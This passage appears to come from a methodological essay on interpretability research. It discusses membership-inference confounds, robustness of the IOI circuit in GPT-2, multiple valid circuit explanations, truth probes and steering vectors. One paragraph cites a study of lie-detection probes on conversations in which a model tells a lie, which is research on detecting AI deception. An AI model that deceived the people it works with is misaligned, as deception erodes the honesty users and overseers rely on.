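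But all four templates contained the same documents, which came from a dataset called WikiMIA. Those labelled as training documents were older Wikipedia pages and the rest were newer ones, so the classifier might have been detecting a page's age. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how easy that is with a classifier that used only the words on the page, without a language model. This classifier identified 94.7% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, and the best published method that used a language model identified 43.2%. The labels are also doubtful. Yu and colleagues date the newer pages from February 2018 onwards, but their models came out in 2024 and may well have been trained on many of those pages.

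Yu and colleagues also matched documents by topic, which does not match them by age. On a second dataset, of book extracts, their scores were between 0.84 and 0.97, but Das and colleagues reached 0.91 on it from the words alone. On a third, their scores dropped to between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the two groups of documents coming from different collections, but that difference should have made the groups easier to tell apart.

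Collecting new items the same way would not solve the problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that an updated dataset, WikiMIA-24, probably has the same weakness because its makers changed the dates but kept the procedure.

Templates can also share the position of the important words. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) tested probes that detect whether a statement is true. The probes transferred quite well to short conversations in which the model tells a lie at the end, but very poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. A set of wordings that always put the lie last would have made the probes appear to work in conversations generally. The five alternates for the six heads are similarly limited because they all end with the object followed by "to". One author can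 easily repeat such a pattern without noticing, so it helps to have a second person write some of the templates.

### A robust circuit with a doubtful explanation

The testing method can also be a shared flaw. According to the usual explanation of the IOI circuit, GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. One adds "Mary was happy" after the opening about the store, just before John gives someone a drink. Both names now occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no name to output. Another variant adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes Mary the most repeated name and should, if anything, favour John.

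They ran 200 prompts of each kind through the full model and through the original 26-head circuit:

| Mentions of the right name | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit strongly prefers the right name on every variant, and its preference doesn't weaken with each extra mention as the full model's does. The circuit therefore can't be a good description of what the model does on these prompts, although it looks very robust if judged only by its answers.

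Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers switch off the rest of the model. On the original prompts, only the giver's name occurs twice, so the circuit includes a route for detecting only that repetition. On the new prompts, averaging the activations on all other routes hides the repetition of "Mary" but not "John", so the circuit receives information about only the name it should discard. In the full model, head (8,6) attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

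They then looked for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found contained all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, plus 10 edges when the prompt mentioned the right name twice and 20 when it mentioned the name three times. Their faithfulness was 77% and 78%, respectively.

The claim that the same heads matter therefore held up well, and most of the heads also seemed to do similar work. The explanation held up less well. It correctly implies that repeating Mary's name should hurt, but it doesn't imply that the model should still prefer "Mary", which it does by a factor of about 8 when her name appears twice and 3 when it appears three times. Name order may be part of the reason, because the model does better when the recipient's name comes first, and head (2,2) attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

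More templates of the original kind would not have revealed any of this, since the recipient's name occurs only once in each of them. Wang and colleagues had tried prompts with both names repeated, but only on the full model. Testing an explanation requires comparing the circuit with the model on prompts where the explanation could prove wrong.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even after such a test, more than one explanation may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each of what their neurons compute, or about 45,500 in total.

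They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for sets of neurons that matched the steps of each. A perfect match meant that changing those neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so each of these explanations had already passed on the whole task. More inputs of the same kind could not have distinguished them. Agreement across templates likewise cannot distinguish two explanations that imply the same result on every template.

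It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, which are much larger and learn many tasks at once. In the experiments with small networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, but training one network on up to four functions reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. A researcher who only wants to predict or control the behaviour can use any explanation that makes this possible. Uniqueness matters when the researcher claims that the model uses one algorithm rather than another.

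Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without identifying that explanation. They alter parts of each model outside its circuit to make variants that should work the same way. They check whether activations are as similar between the two models as they are among variants of one model. A score of 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the models. For IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the families. Researchers could perhaps adapt this method to compare two templates in one model. High similarity would support the claim that the parts do the same work, but it would not show what that work is.

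### Probes and steering directions

A probe or a steering direction can work on many templates even if the model doesn't use that direction when left alone.

A probe may also be tracking the wrong property. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on unseen statements of this kind. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly every statement. They may have learned whether the city and country match, which is the same as truth only when the sentence contains no "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. Testing more cities with the original template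 would not have exposed the mistake.

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with a template that asks the model to assess whether the statement is correct. This instruction significantly changed the probes' directions and how well they transferred, sometimes for the better. A probe trained without the instruction therefore needs retesting before anyone relies on it with the instruction.

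Studies of probes across tasks differ on how general truth directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal and that probes transfer only between tasks whose directions align. However, it counts any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which includes angles just over 60 degrees. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more favourable to generality, and finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

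The clearest evidence that similar behaviour need not mean a similar mechanism comes from steering directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering directions from seven types of prompt. All seven had the desired effect on average, and none was clearly best. But the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. The directions themselves also often differed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which also used seven prompt types, reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between directions trained on the same data.

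Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why different directions can steer equally well. When the steering strength α is small, adding a direction v to the activations has approximately this effect:

change in logits ≈ αJv,

where J is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each activation. Suppose another direction u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0. Then J(v + u) = Jv, and v + u steers exactly as well as v. Behaviour alone can't show which of them, if either, the model uses.

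Extra templates can help here because J depends on the prompt. A direction that has no effect with one template may have an effect with another, so only directions that have no effect with any of the tested templates remain interchangeable. However, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the ambiguity persists across varied prompts.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. In one experiment, two sentiment directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar sentiment scores. Directions that point largely opposite ways would normally have opposite effects, so perhaps neither had much effect. Two directions count as equally good at steering only if each clearly changes the output compared with no steering.

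### Reading a template that fails

If removing the six heads seems to have no effect on one template, the model may use a different mechanism there, but there are three ordinary explanations to check first.

The model may be unable to do the task in that wording. The eligibility rule in the invented registration detects this before anyone removes an attention head.

In a patching study, the researcher may have copied the activation to the wrong position. For example, the code may always patch the tenth token, even though the second mention of the giver is the tenth token in one template and the twelfth in another. The researcher can check for this by copying the activation at the position of the only name that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, before the first layer. This turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the patching effect should be exactly 1, apart from rounding.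 Any other value points to an error in the positions or the prompts.

The test may also be too weak to detect an effect on the new template. Suppose removing the heads lowered the logit difference by 2 on the discovery template and by 0.4 on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 2.2 for the new one. The second drop isn't statistically significant, but its interval includes 2, so it is no evidence that the templates differ. An interval from 0.1 to 0.7 would show that the heads matter much less on the new template.

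More items will narrow the interval, but they can't fix a method that misses the effect. When Yu and colleagues patched activations at the last token of the prompt, their classifier's score changed by less than 0.01. When they added noise at every position across blocks of layers, the score fell by as much as 0.41. They suggest that the model recovers from a change at one position by using information from the others. Heavy noise can damage almost anything, so the large fall isn't strong evidence that those layers store the relevant information, but the tiny change after patching isn't evidence against it. A useful control is to remove a component already known to matter on that template and see whether the test detects the effect.

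If the model can do the task, the positions line up, and the test could have detected the effect, then the mechanism probably differs. The researcher can look for a circuit on the failing template, repeat the search to allow for noise, and run transfer tests in both directions. Nainani and colleagues searched on the new prompts and found that their variants needed ten or twenty more edges instead of a new set of heads.

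The researcher should run the same checks on templates that pass as on templates that fail. If they look for mistakes only when a template fails, they will explain away some of the failures and keep passes that are just as faulty.

### When one template is enough

A finding that holds on only one template can still be useful if the researcher limits the claim to that template. A company that always runs a model with the same prompt needs to understand only the mechanism behind the model's answers to that prompt. A single template can also refute a general explanation, as the sentence containing "Mary was happy" refuted the simple account of IOI. And researchers who want to compare methods for finding circuits need an example they understand well more than they need a typical one.
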